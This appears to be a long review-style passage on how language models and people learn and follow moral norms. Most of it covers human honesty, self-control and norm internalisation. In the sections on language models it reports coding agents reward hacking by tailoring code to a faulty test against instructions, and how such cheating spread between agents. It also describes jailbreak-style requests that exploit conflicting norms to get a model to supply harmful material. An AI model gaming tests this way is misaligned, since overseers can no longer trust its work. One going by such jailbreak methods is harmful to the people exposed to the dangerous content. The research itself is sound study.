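A program that only reproduced human patterns would have biases about as large as people's. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that language models differed from people in several ways. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all of which newer models have since replaced.

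In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, which is the tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting. The second study, with 474 people, found the same bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

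Asking each question both ways separates a preference for inaction from a bias towards answering "no". Suppose a user is on an important call when a roommate needs help. A model answers "yes" 20% of the time when asked whether to leave the call, and "no" 60% of the time when asked whether to stay on it. Since "no" to staying means leaving, its answers support leaving 40% of the time on average, which shows a mild preference for inaction. The 40-point gap between the two wordings shows the bias towards "no".

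In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version trained only to predict text showed neither, nor did Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from fine-tuning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer, rather than from human text. A chatbot's moral judgments are a poor guide to what a learner would pick up from text alone.

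Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up. Reversing the question, as Cheung and colleagues did, guards against one effect of how a question is presented, but not all such effects.

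### Conventions among agents

If precedents guide language models, the models should also pick up standards from one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. As *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes it, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list in every round, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they do not. The whole population eventually settled on one word, although agents dealt with only one partner at a time.

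Sometimes the population settled on a word that single agents were unlikely to pick. This may happen because agents react differently to failure depending on which word they used, which testing them one at a time would not reveal. Suppose 60 of 100 agents start with word A and 40 with B. After a mismatch, the agent that said A switches half the time, but the one that said B switches only a fifth of the time. A then loses an average of 0.3 agents per mismatch, so B will probably win even though fewer agents started with it.

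Critics objected that the results could reflect "data leakage", meaning that the models' training text contained similar games. Ashery and colleagues disputed this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but accepted that more work was needed. The two sides may be explaining different things. An agent could have learned from text that repeating a successful word is a good strategy, but knowing this would not let it predict which word its population will choose.

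The agents in this game learn a convention rather than a norm in the full sense. They use the same word because they are rewarded for matching, and none of them demands that another use the right word.

### How cheating spreads

Experiments on cheating come closer to studying a norm, because the agents receive an explicit rule and see whether others get away with breaking it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by tailoring its code to the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents.

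Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked accepted or rejected. The table shows how often agents cheated as the number of accepted cheats in the record rose.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
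| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for every Claude model or task, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An accepted cheat is evidence about both parts of a norm, its prevalence and the apparent demand to follow it. It shows that at least one teammate breaks the rule and that whoever accepts the work does not enforce it. Vaid changed only the demand by keeping the cheat and altering its label. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The agents were therefore sensitive to disapproval, but most still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents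 that saw them cheated anyway.

Part of the reason may be that a rejected cheat still shows agents how to cheat. Among agents working alone, seeing an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, though this increase is much smaller than the one in the table. Telling the agents that the snippet came from an accepted teammate made no further difference.

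Warnings are a cleaner test of demand. An honest agent posted a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". A teammate's demand therefore had much less effect when the official check had contradicted it. Children probably learn something similar when a parent forbids what a teacher allows. But an agent that cared only about getting its code accepted would behave the same way, because the label also shows what will pass. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the accepted cheat to agents whose own work will not be checked by that test.

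Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating therefore spread without any sign of acceptance. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the networks had spread a particular trick more than the idea that cheating was allowed.

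In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the terms of Leibo and colleagues, the new standard had not consolidated, because it existed in the text of the conversation and mostly disappeared with it. A person who learns at work that everyone cheats, by contrast, keeps that lesson after leaving work.

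### Knowing the right action and not taking it

All the agents in Vaid's experiments had read the rule, so their cheating raises the question of whether language models show anything like weakness of will. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) studied what they call the knowing-doing gap, in which a model fails to act on knowledge it has. They tested models on noughts and crosses and on "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

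Suppose one lever has given an average reward of 5 over ten pulls and another gave 4 on its only pull. A model might correctly explain that it should try the second lever again to learn more, but then pull the first. Schmied and colleagues describe two related failings. Greediness is settling too early on the action that has given the best rewards so far, and frequency bias is repeating whichever action appears most often in the prompt. A system that continues patterns would be especially prone to frequency bias. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning narrowed the gap between what they concluded and what they did, which suggests that the gap was partly due to a lack of practice in acting on conclusions.

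In people, weakness of will means acting against a judgment one still holds. A lever offers little temptation, and a model's written explanation may not be the judgment that guides its choice. Vaid's cheating agents are closer to a moral case, but many of them wrote that the approach was allowed, since it had been accepted before. These agents resemble the hungry man who reinterprets his moral code more than the one who takes the sandwich knowing it is wrong. A clear case would need an agent that performs the act while still judging it forbidden, including when a researcher asks about it in a fresh conversation.

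### Is their morality shallow?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) describes how chatbots can fail when their norms conflict in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Developers fine-tune chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a user who wants something dangerous can invent a story that makes refusing seem unhelpful. Millière tried such requests on DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but the answer still supplied the harmful material.

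Millière concludes that fine-tuning gives models shallow dispositions. It leaves dangerous abilities in place but makes them harder to elicit with ordinary requests. It also teaches responses to particular kinds of prompt, so a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb will refuse a similar request about a missile, but may comply when the request brings in a competing norm. The disposition that the wording activates most strongly then determines the response. People fall for confidence tricks too, especially when they are rushed or upset, but Millière thinks they are far more resilient because they can step back and deliberate. For example, someone asked urgently for a password by a supposed colleague can consider what would happen if they refused, or look for another way to help.

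According to Millière, real deliberation requires an agent to notice conflicts between norms in unfamiliar settings, judge how much each norm matters there, resolve the conflict in a principled way, and act on the result. He sees promise in OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. This training made the o1 model better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. But in one test against the most effective attacks, o1 still failed 28% of the time.

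Work by Leibo and colleagues suggests a strong reply, that most human morality is shallow in the same sense. People recognise violations quickly and seldom deliberate about how to behave. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that deliberation often defends what a person already believes, and argue that people are harder to talk out of implicit norms than explicit ones. Someone who feels that an act is disgusting will usually still refuse after losing the argument, whereas someone who relies on reasoning can be misled by a clever argument. If so, models may need more thoroughly consolidated norms, and teaching them to deliberate could give attackers something else to manipulate. Millière's own tests partly support this, since he got R1 to produce harmful text by asking it to reason about whether the text was acceptable.

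The reply works best for familiar wrongs. Consolidated norms against lying and causing harm do not settle what to do when honesty will hurt someone, and the attackers Millière describes look for such conflicts. His comparison of models with people is less well supported, because it rests on general research into moral thinking and confidence tricks, not on a test that gave people and models the same requests.

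The models he discusses are also old. Vaid's agents faced a conflict between passing the tests and obeying the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 handled it correctly every time it could see a cheat that would be accepted, while GPT-5.6 Luna almost always cheated. So not all language models are susceptible to such conflicts. But Claude's perfect record on one kind of problem could be explained equally well by deliberation or by a well-trained habit of reporting faulty tests.

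## Does following a moral norm take self-control?

Honest behaviour in people can come from deliberation or habit. A man who doesn't take an unguarded sandwich may have resisted a strong urge, or he may have felt no urge at all.

Under the Will hypothesis, people are selfish by default and need cognitive control to be honest, while under the Grace hypothesis, they are honest by default and need control to cheat. In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) proposed a way to reconcile the two: each person has a moral default, honest or dishonest, and control allows them to depart from it.

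These hypotheses differ in what should happen when something weakens control, such as having to remember a string of letters:

| Hypothesis | Effect on people who usually cheat | Effect on people who are usually honest |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Cheat more | Cheat more |
| Grace | Cheat less | Cheat less |
| Moral default | Cheat more | Cheat less |

If the moral-default hypothesis is right, experiments that report only averages will produce conflicting results. Suppose a memory task raises cheating by 10 percentage points among habitual cheaters and lowers it by 10 among honest people. Average cheating then falls by 4 points in a sample that is 70% honest, which looks like evidence for Grace, and rises by 4 points in a sample that is 30% honest, which looks like evidence for Will. Because the moral-default hypothesis fits both results, neither supports it much unless researchers measure people's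 defaults separately.

In most of the models of self-control described earlier, a person can use control either to follow a moral norm or to break one. For Shenhav and colleagues, control is worth the effort when a person's automatic response differs from the one with the best expected result. A habitual thief might therefore make an effort to pay in a shop where he wants to stay welcome, and an honest man might make an effort to steal if he were starving. On Sripada's account, the thief has to stop pulses of desire and the honest man has to stop pulses of guilt. Bello and Bridewell also allow for a controlled decision to steal. In Clarion, whether honesty or theft takes control depends on whether the modeller gives the implicit level honest or dishonest habits. None of these models derives a person's automatic response from anything more basic.

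### Distraction and reaction times

Speer and colleagues list behavioural findings on both sides. In some studies, people cheated more when they were short of sleep, pressed for time or tired from a demanding task. The last finding depends on ego depletion, for which the evidence is weak. In other studies, people under time pressure were more honest, and people told to lie took longer to answer than people told to tell the truth.

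In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had people roll dice in private and report the results for money while remembering strings of letters. In two of the three experiments, people lied less when the strings were longer. This supports the Grace hypothesis, but the lack of an effect in the other experiment suggests that the effect is small or depends on details of the task.

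The default may also depend on the situation. In 2019 Köbis and colleagues combined many experiments that encouraged people to rely on intuition. They found that intuition led to more lying when the victim was abstract, such as an experimenter's budget, but made no significant difference when the victim was a particular person. The hungry man might therefore take a sandwich from a supermarket chain without a struggle but be unable to take one from a colleague's lunchbox. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, a 2026 paper on the same contrast, describes the evidence on the wider question as conflicting.

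*Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios* (Li et al., 2024) uses reaction times to argue for Will. Participants saw 20 dots in a square divided by a diagonal and clicked to show which side had more. A click for the left side paid 0.02 yuan and a click for the right paid 0.2 yuan, whether or not it was correct. People therefore had a reason to cheat whenever there were more dots on the left. The difference was obvious in some of these trials and hard to see in others.

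The first study had 67 students. Li and colleagues called 31 of them honest because they never chose the better-paid right side when the left clearly had more dots. The other 36 did so about 24 times each, out of 68 opportunities. On 100 ambiguous trials, honest students chose the right side 42 times on average and the others 67 times. The honest students also took longer on these trials, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The difference was clearer in a second study of 95 students, where honest students took 665 milliseconds and the others 551. Li and colleagues conclude that honest people were using control to restrain their self-interest.

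A simpler explanation is that honest students had to compare the dots, whereas someone who just wanted the money could click for the right side without looking closely. The trials with an obvious answer test the Will hypothesis better, because there an honest student knowingly gave up nine-tenths of the payment. In the first study, honest students were not significantly slower than the others on these trials. In the second, Li and colleagues measured how much longer people took when the correct answer paid less than when an equally obvious answer paid more. This delay did not differ between the groups. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into reaction times, since a slow answer does not show what the person was doing in the meantime.

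### Scanning people while they cheat

Greene and Paxton (2009) looked for signs of control in the brain. They told 35 participants that the study was about whether people could predict the future, and paid them for correctly predicting coin flips. Participants recorded their predictions in advance on some trials, but on others they only reported afterwards whether they had been right, so they could lie. Greene and Paxton classed 14 participants as dishonest because they reported improbably many wins, and 14 as honest, with the other seven in between.

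The honest group showed no extra activity in control regions when they admitted losses they could have hidden, and were no slower to respond, as Grace predicts. The dishonest group showed extra activity when they admitted losses, as Will predicts, but also when they reported wins and had the chance to lie. If cheating was their default, they should not have needed control to cheat. Perhaps they used control to decide each time whether to cheat, and not only to resist cheating.

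Greene and Paxton could not tell which reported wins were lies, because some of the predictions were correct. Speer and colleagues solved this with a spot-the-difference game. They told 40 people in a scanner that each pair of cartoons contained three differences, and paid them 5, 20 or 40 cents whenever they reported finding all three. Half of the 144 pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who reported three in those pairs had apparently cheated. The researchers said the study was about visual search for marketing purposes, and nobody guessed its real subject.

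On average, people cheated on 26% of their opportunities, but half of them cheated on 14% or fewer. They cheated more often when there were two differences (36%) than when there was one (16%). The size of the reward had no detectable effect. While deciding what to report, people who cheated more had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region linked with expecting rewards. When they had a chance to cheat, more honest people had more activity in regions linked with thinking about oneself. Speer and colleagues suggest that these people were protecting their image of themselves as honest.

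The main finding concerns the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps people stop a response. Speer and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the log-odds of cheating on each trial from activity in this region (IFG), activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), and how often the person cheated overall (C):

log-odds = −1.58 + 0.13 × ACC + 0.42 × IFG + 1.60 × C − 0.38 × IFG × C

The effect of one extra unit of IFG activity is therefore 0.42 − 0.38 × C. If C counts standard deviations from the average, as it seems to, an extra unit raises the predicted chance of cheating from 17% to 24% for someone who cheats an average amount (C = 0), and lowers it from 83% to 78% for someone two standard deviations above the average (C = 2). The association between activity and cheating thus reverses, as the moral-default hypothesis predicts.

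But the direction changes only when C exceeds 1.1, which corresponds to cheating on more than about 55% of opportunities. On these figures, the Grace hypothesis fits most of the participants and the Will hypothesis fits a small minority. Speer and colleagues place people on a continuum from honest to dishonest, and the typical student seems to be far from its midpoint.

The statistics also make the result look stronger than it is. Speer and colleagues chose brain regions where the difference in activity between honest and dishonest decisions was related to how often these same participants cheated. They were therefore likely to find the same relation again when they put those regions into the trial-by-trial model. The model did predict cheating well on trials they had held back, but it also had a separate baseline for each person, so some of this success may have come from differences in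 how often people cheated overall.

Some of the apparent cheating may have been honest error. People had six seconds to search each pair of pictures and expected to find three differences. A careful person who mistakenly thought she had seen a third would look like a mostly honest participant who cheated once or twice, and her uncertainty might itself activate control regions. Speer and colleagues tested the pictures on 205 other people to reduce such mistakes, but could not rule them out on every trial.

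### Replicating the moral default

In *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on the scanner study, Abe (2020) described control as a flexible means of overriding a tendency toward either honesty or dishonesty. Abe also suggested checking whether a cheater's honesty and an honest person's cheating produce the same pattern of activity within the region. In *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) trained a classifier to distinguish the two, and it was correct for 78% of people it had not been trained on. The patterns may differ because cheaters have to inhibit a desire for money to be honest, while honest people have to inhibit a desire to think well of themselves to cheat. The region may instead respond to whether an act follows or violates a norm. The analysis used the same 40 people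 as the original study, so it is not an independent replication.

Most research of this kind infers that people were exerting control from activity in a brain region linked with control. This reverse inference can be wrong because most regions do several things. In a separate study from the same group, *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) addressed this problem by recording people's brainwaves during a Stroop task, which is known to demand control. They then looked for the same pattern while people played spot-the-difference. According to a press release from the Society for Neuroscience (SfN), stronger theta-band activity went with more honesty among cheaters and more cheating among honest people.

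This study is good evidence for the moral-default hypothesis because it used a different method and defined the signature of control independently. But it came from the same researchers and used the same game. Both studies also defined a person's moral default simply as how often that person cheated in the experiment. A stronger test would measure the default in one task, then weaken control in another and see whether each person became more or less honest.

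Researchers can use stress to test whether following a moral norm takes self-control, because there is evidence that stress impairs control and makes people rely more on habit. *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty* (2023) reports that the effect of stress on cheating depended on how honest people usually were. But this pattern changed depending on which of the most extreme participants the researchers excluded, so the experiment does not settle the question.

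### Timing without a separate control process

There may be no need for a process that overrides the default. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A neurocomputational model of altruistic choice and its implications*, reproduced similar patterns of timing and brain activity with a model in which people only compare values. Their participants decided in a scanner whether to accept proposals that divided money between themselves and a stranger. If they refused, each person got $50. The model gives each proposal a value:

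value = w_self × (own payment − 50) + w_other × (other's payment − 50)

The weights w_self and w_other represent how much the person cares about each payment. The decision is then modeled as evidence accumulation, in which a running total starts at zero and moves at each moment by an amount proportional to the value, plus random noise. The person accepts when the total reaches an upper barrier and refuses when it reaches a lower one. A large positive or negative value takes the total to a barrier quickly. When the value is near zero, the total takes longer to reach a barrier and may reach either one.

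Suppose a man's weights are 0.8 for himself and 0.2 for the stranger. An offer of $20 for him and $60 for the stranger has a value of 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 10 = −22, so he quickly refuses. An offer of $40 for him and $90 for the stranger has a value of 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 40 = 0, so he decides slowly and accepts about half the time. Most of his generous choices will be slow because they come from close decisions like this one, where the two options have nearly equal value. An observer might mistake the delay for an effort to overcome selfishness.

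If the first payment were $35 instead of $40, the value would be −4 and he would prefer to refuse, but noise would sometimes take the total to the upper barrier and he would be generous by accident. Hutcherson and colleagues therefore suggest that some generous acts are mistakes. Their model also accounts for the stronger activity they saw in two brain regions during generous choices. One region is linked with valuing options and the other with considering other people.

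The same mechanism could produce the moral-default pattern. Suppose a mostly honest woman faces weak temptations half the time and strong ones the other half. Let v be the average speed at which the total moves towards honesty, with barriers at 1 and −1 and a noise level of 1. Standard formulas give the probability of an honest choice as 1/(1 + e^(−2v)) and the average time as tanh(v)/v. If v is 2 for weak temptations, she is honest 98% of the time and takes 0.48 seconds. If v is 0.2 for strong temptations, she is honest 60% of the time and takes 0.99 seconds. Overall, her honest choices take an average of 0.67 seconds and her dishonest ones 0.97, because nearly all of her cheating happens under strong temptation, when the decision is close and takes longer.

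For a habitual cheater with the opposite values of v, honest choices would be slower. A brain region that is active while people compare the options would be active for longer when either the cheater or the honest person departs from their usual behaviour. Even the Stroop comparison does not rule out this explanation. Incongruent words also make two responses compete closely, so the brainwaves may reflect the difficulty of the choice.

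But Hutcherson and colleagues studied generosity, so applying their model to cheating is an extrapolation. Evidence accumulation is also compatible with control if control changes the weights. A man who reminds himself that he is honest might give the norm more weight for a few seconds, much as Christina does when she shifts her priorities from the cookie to the run. To distinguish this from fixed weights, researchers could compare honest and dishonest choices that are equally difficult. If the signs of control still depended on whether people were departing from their default, a comparison of fixed values would not be enough to explain them.

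### Changing compliance by stimulating the brain

Brain stimulation can show whether a region affects a decision, whereas scans only show what activity accompanies it. Knoch and colleagues (2006) studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People often reject very unequal offers, even though this costs them money. The researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region toward the front and side of the brain, in some of their 52 participants. These people accepted offers of 4 francs out of 20 about 45% of the time, compared with about 9% for people who received sham stimulation and about 15% for people stimulated on the left side.

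The people with right-sided stimulation still judged the low offers to be very unfair. They knew the norm as well as anyone else but were less willing to pay to uphold it. (Rejecting an offer punishes somebody else's unfairness, so the experiment concerns enforcing a norm more than following one.)

Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013) studied people who had to decide how much money to share. In some rounds, the recipient could punish them for giving too little. The researchers passed a weak current through the scalp over the right lateral prefrontal cortex to make that region more or less excitable. When the region was more excitable, people gave more under the threat of punishment but less when they could not be punished. Making the region less excitable reversed both effects. The stimulation did not change what people thought was fair or how much punishment they expected.

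These results don't fit well with a simple version of Will, in which a stronger prefrontal cortex makes people behave better. The region might instead help people adjust to incentives, since giving more pays only when the recipient can punish a small gift.

Maréchal and colleagues (2017) found a result that does not fit this explanation. Their 145 participants rolled a die in private ten times and could earn 9 Swiss francs for each favourable result they reported. After sham stimulation, people misreported about 37% of their unfavourable rolls. After stimulation that made the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex more excitable, they misreported only about 15%, although nobody could catch them lying. The stimulation mainly affected people who seemed torn between honesty and money, and did not reduce the number who lied at every opportunity. It also made no difference when the money went to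 someone else.

This stimulation result is the strongest causal evidence that control can support honesty, but it does not show that honest people needed control. It is also a weak test of the moral-default hypothesis, because a die-rolling task cannot identify individual lies and Speer and colleagues' main finding concerned a different region on the left side. Stimulation might also have increased the weight people gave to honesty, in which case an evidence-accumulation model could explain the result too.

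Later studies support some of these findings. Knoch and colleagues reported in 2008 that an electric current over the same region also made people accept more unfair offers. In 2015 Strang and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the region and found that people adjusted their giving less to the threat of punishment, which agrees with part of Ruff's result. But such studies test fairly few people. In 2015 Horvath and colleagues reviewed research on single sessions of electrical stimulation and found no reliable effects on cognition, although other researchers disputed their methods. The finding on honesty in particular needs replication by independent laboratories.

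### When people know a norm but do not follow it

The stimulation studies are relevant to how a model should connect judging with acting. In Cushman's theory, a stored aversion to an act both deters people from it and makes it seem wrong. If stimulation had only weakened that aversion, people should also have judged the act less harshly. Leibo and colleagues also use one prediction network for what a person says and does. Their model can answer "is this fair?" and "do you accept?" differently because the contexts differ, but it doesn't explain why disrupting one brain region should change only the second answer.

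The separation is easier to explain if people first retrieve the norm and then decide how much weight to give it. Bello and Bridewell's account has these two steps, as does Shenhav and colleagues' theory if the norm contributes to the value of an outcome. Olson's program has only the first step, because it determines what is permissible without any competing desire.

A person's judgments and actions can differ even when both depend on the same representation of the norm. Suppose he rates an offer's unfairness at 6, and rejecting the offer would cost him 4 francs. Saying that it is unfair costs him nothing. To decide whether to reject it, he multiplies the 6 by a weight and compares the result with the 4 francs. With a weight of 1, the unfairness counts for 6 and he rejects the offer. With a weight of 0.5, it counts for only 3 and he accepts, though he would still rate the unfairness at 6.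 This explanation requires something other than the judgment to set the weight.

### How a norm could stop needing control

Kara-Yakoubian (2023, *Cognitive control serves to override the moral default*) reports that Speer and colleagues' review, *Cognitive control and dishonesty*, leaves open how far moral defaults come from nature or upbringing and whether they last throughout life. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010, *Norm internalization in artificial societies*) built agents that acquire something like an honest default from their community.

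Their agents begin by believing that a norm exists, that it applies to them, and that others punish violations. These beliefs produce a goal of obeying the norm, but at first the goal depends on the expected punishment. For example, a driver initially stops at a red light because he expects a fine if he doesn't. Once he has internalised the norm, he stops because the norm requires it, and would stop even if there were no fine.

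*Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2015) describes two deeper levels of internalisation. The norm can become an ordinary personal goal, as when someone gives up meat for ethical reasons and later comes to dislike the taste. It can also become a habit, so that a driver brakes at a red light without deciding to. The driver may still believe in the norm, but that belief is no longer why he stops. The program models only the first level in detail, although it carries out an internalised norm automatically.

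What drives the process is salience, a number between 0 and 1 that tracks how important a norm seems in the group. In the 2010 version, an agent adds up weighted cues after each round:

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself obeys or breaks the norm | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Each neighbour who obeys | +0.33 |
| Each neighbour who breaks the norm unpunished | −0.66 |
| Each punishment that only imposes a cost | +0.33 |
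| Each punishment that also states the norm | +0.99 |

Suppose an agent obeys a norm, two neighbours obey it, and three break it unpunished. The total is 0.99 + 0.66 − 1.98 = −0.33, so salience falls. If someone punishes one of the three and tells him which norm he broke, the total becomes 0.99 + 0.66 − 1.32 + 0.99 = 1.32, and salience rises. A rebuke therefore raises salience more than a fine does, because everyone who hears it learns that the group still demands the behaviour. The program scales these totals before adding them to the current salience.

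Before internalising a norm, an agent in these simulations obeys only if it estimates the chance of punishment to be above 30%. In the 2015 version, it internalises the norm when salience reaches 1 and it has made the same decision at least ten times in a row. It then obeys without calculating. This saves effort, much as an experienced driver saves effort by stopping at red lights without considering whether it is worthwhile.

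But the agent still tracks salience, so it can return to deliberate control. It drops an internalised norm if the norm's salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation is more salient. It can also suspend a norm in an emergency. An agent at a green light compares the salience of the traffic rule with the urgency of an approaching ambulance, and stops if the urgency is higher. Something similar has to happen when a policeman waves a driver through a red light.

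Andrighetto and colleagues tested the idea with 100 agents playing prisoner's dilemmas, ten of whom taught the norm of cooperating. In one experiment, punishment became impossible after 600 rounds, and cooperation lasted longer when there were more internalisers. Agents that knew the norm but could not internalise it defected once the risk of punishment seemed low enough. Even internalisers gave up the norm when they saw enough unpunished defections. Andrighetto and colleagues regard this as useful, since agents that never reconsidered would go on obeying a norm that everyone else had abandoned.

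The later study simulated a market in which 50 agents asked one another for computing services. Sharing a service kept the provider busy for a while, so a selfish agent would always ask and never share. Agents could adopt a norm of always sharing or a norm of sharing only when the service would be of high quality. At first a provider could serve any number of clients well, and agents internalised the norm of always sharing. After step 2,000 each provider could serve only three clients well, and agents began to switch to the second norm. They switched back when clients became willing to accept low quality, and returned to the second norm when clients became demanding. When no agents knew the norms at the start, none ever learned them, but having 10% know them was enough for others to learn them.

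Villatoro and colleagues also mixed internalisers with model-free learners that considered only their own payoffs. The share of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of internalisers. This does not show that internalisation caused the improvement, because the two kinds of agent differed in other ways. The selfish learners never punished, because punishing reduced their payoff by 1 unit. The internalisers ignored this loss when deciding whether to punish. A fairer comparison would use agents that recognise and enforce the norms but calculate every time whether to obey.

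These agents provide at most the lowest level of evidence about people. The researchers based the weights on psychological work about which cues make norms salient, but they did not fit them to anyone's behaviour, and they acknowledge that the conditions for internalising a norm need laboratory tests. An agent calculates what to do until it internalises a norm and then obeys it, so it never has to resist wanting to defect. The model offers an explanation of how a person could become honest by default, but it would need a competing impulse to show how much self-control it takes to keep to a partly internalised norm.

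## What people learn from the outcomes of moral choices

The agents in Andrighetto and colleagues' model learn how much a norm matters by watching who obeys it and who gets punished. People can also learn from how their own choices turn out. Suppose the hungry man takes the sandwich after all and leaves a note promising to pay the next day. The note blows away, and the shop assistant has to pay for the sandwich out of her wages. The man regrets what he did, and this could affect his later choices in several ways.

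He might lower the stored value of taking unguarded food, as in Cushman's theory of learned aversions. He might revise a prediction and expect notes to get lost. If he learns norms as rules, he would learn little from the lost note alone. He would learn more from a rebuke by the assistant, though by the size principle he might apply it only to very similar cases. Or he might rely less on calculations of harm in general, because he had wrongly calculated that breaking the rule would do none.

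| What he revises | Another unguarded sandwich | A chance to tell a kind lie | He hears that the wind was a freak gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the act | Less willing to take it | No change | No change |
| A prediction about notes | Less willing to take it | No change | Willing again |
| A rule, after a rebuke | Less willing to take it | No change | No change |
| Trust in cost-benefit reasoning | Less willing to take it | Less willing to lie | Depends on how he learned |

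Leibo and colleagues would treat the episode as another precedent. Its influence would depend on which later situations remind him of it. The kind lie is the most useful test because it has little in common with the sandwich, except that both involve breaking a rule for a supposedly good result.

### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments that tested for this last kind of learning in 2,328 participants, nearly all from the UK. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen by fear or cold blocks the rope ladder to the deck. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the people below him escape. Participants rated how right the act would be, made their choice, read what happened, and rated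 the outcome from −100 to 100.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two worlds. In the first, cost-benefit reasoning always worked. If the participant pushed the man, everyone else got out, and if not, they all drowned. In the second, following the rule always worked. If the participant did not push the man, the man soon stumbled and fell, which cleared the ladder. If the participant pushed him, the man pulled the ladder down with him.

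In the first experiment, with 387 people, the share who chose the cost-benefit option rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last when that option led to good outcomes. It fell from 56% to 44% when following rules led to good outcomes. Choices shifted in the same directions in all four experiments. Moral ratings of the acts changed less, and the change was significant in only some of the experiments. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people took the rating question to be about the act itself, regardless of its results.

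The shift in choices does not show what people had learned. In eight dilemmas, acting meant doing what cost-benefit reasoning favours, such as pushing the man. In the other five, it meant doing what a rule favours, such as resigning from a laboratory that experiments on animals. When cost-benefit reasoning worked, acting therefore turned out well in eight of the 13 dilemmas. Someone who had learned that acting turns out well, but nothing about ways of deciding, would choose the cost-benefit option in those eight, or 62% of the time.

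### Strategies or acts?

Maier and colleagues compared six models to distinguish between these possibilities. Three are about strategies (cost-benefit reasoning or following rules), and three are about acts (taking the proposed action or not). Each set has a model-free learner, a model-based learner and a version that never learns.

The model-free strategy learner updates Q, the value of the strategy that produced the choice, using Q ← Q + α(rating − Q), where the rating is the participant's rating of the outcome divided by 100. The model-based strategy learner estimates how likely each strategy is to turn out well. If a person has used a strategy n times with g good outcomes, the estimate is (a + g)/(2a + n), where a is the strength of the initial belief that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Both learners then choose a strategy at random, with a higher probability for the one with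 the higher Q or estimate.

Suppose a is 2 and a woman uses cost-benefit reasoning three times with good results. She pushes the man off the ladder, buys stolen bank records to convict tax evaders, and stays in her job at the animal laboratory. If she learns about strategies, her estimate is now 5/7 (0.71) for cost-benefit reasoning and still 0.5 for rules, which she has not tried. If she learns about acts, she has seen acting succeed twice and not acting succeed once, so her estimates are close, at 4/6 (0.67) and 3/5 (0.60). When she is next asked to do something that a rule favours, she will probably refuse if she has learned about strategies, but lean slightly towards doing it if she has learned about acts.

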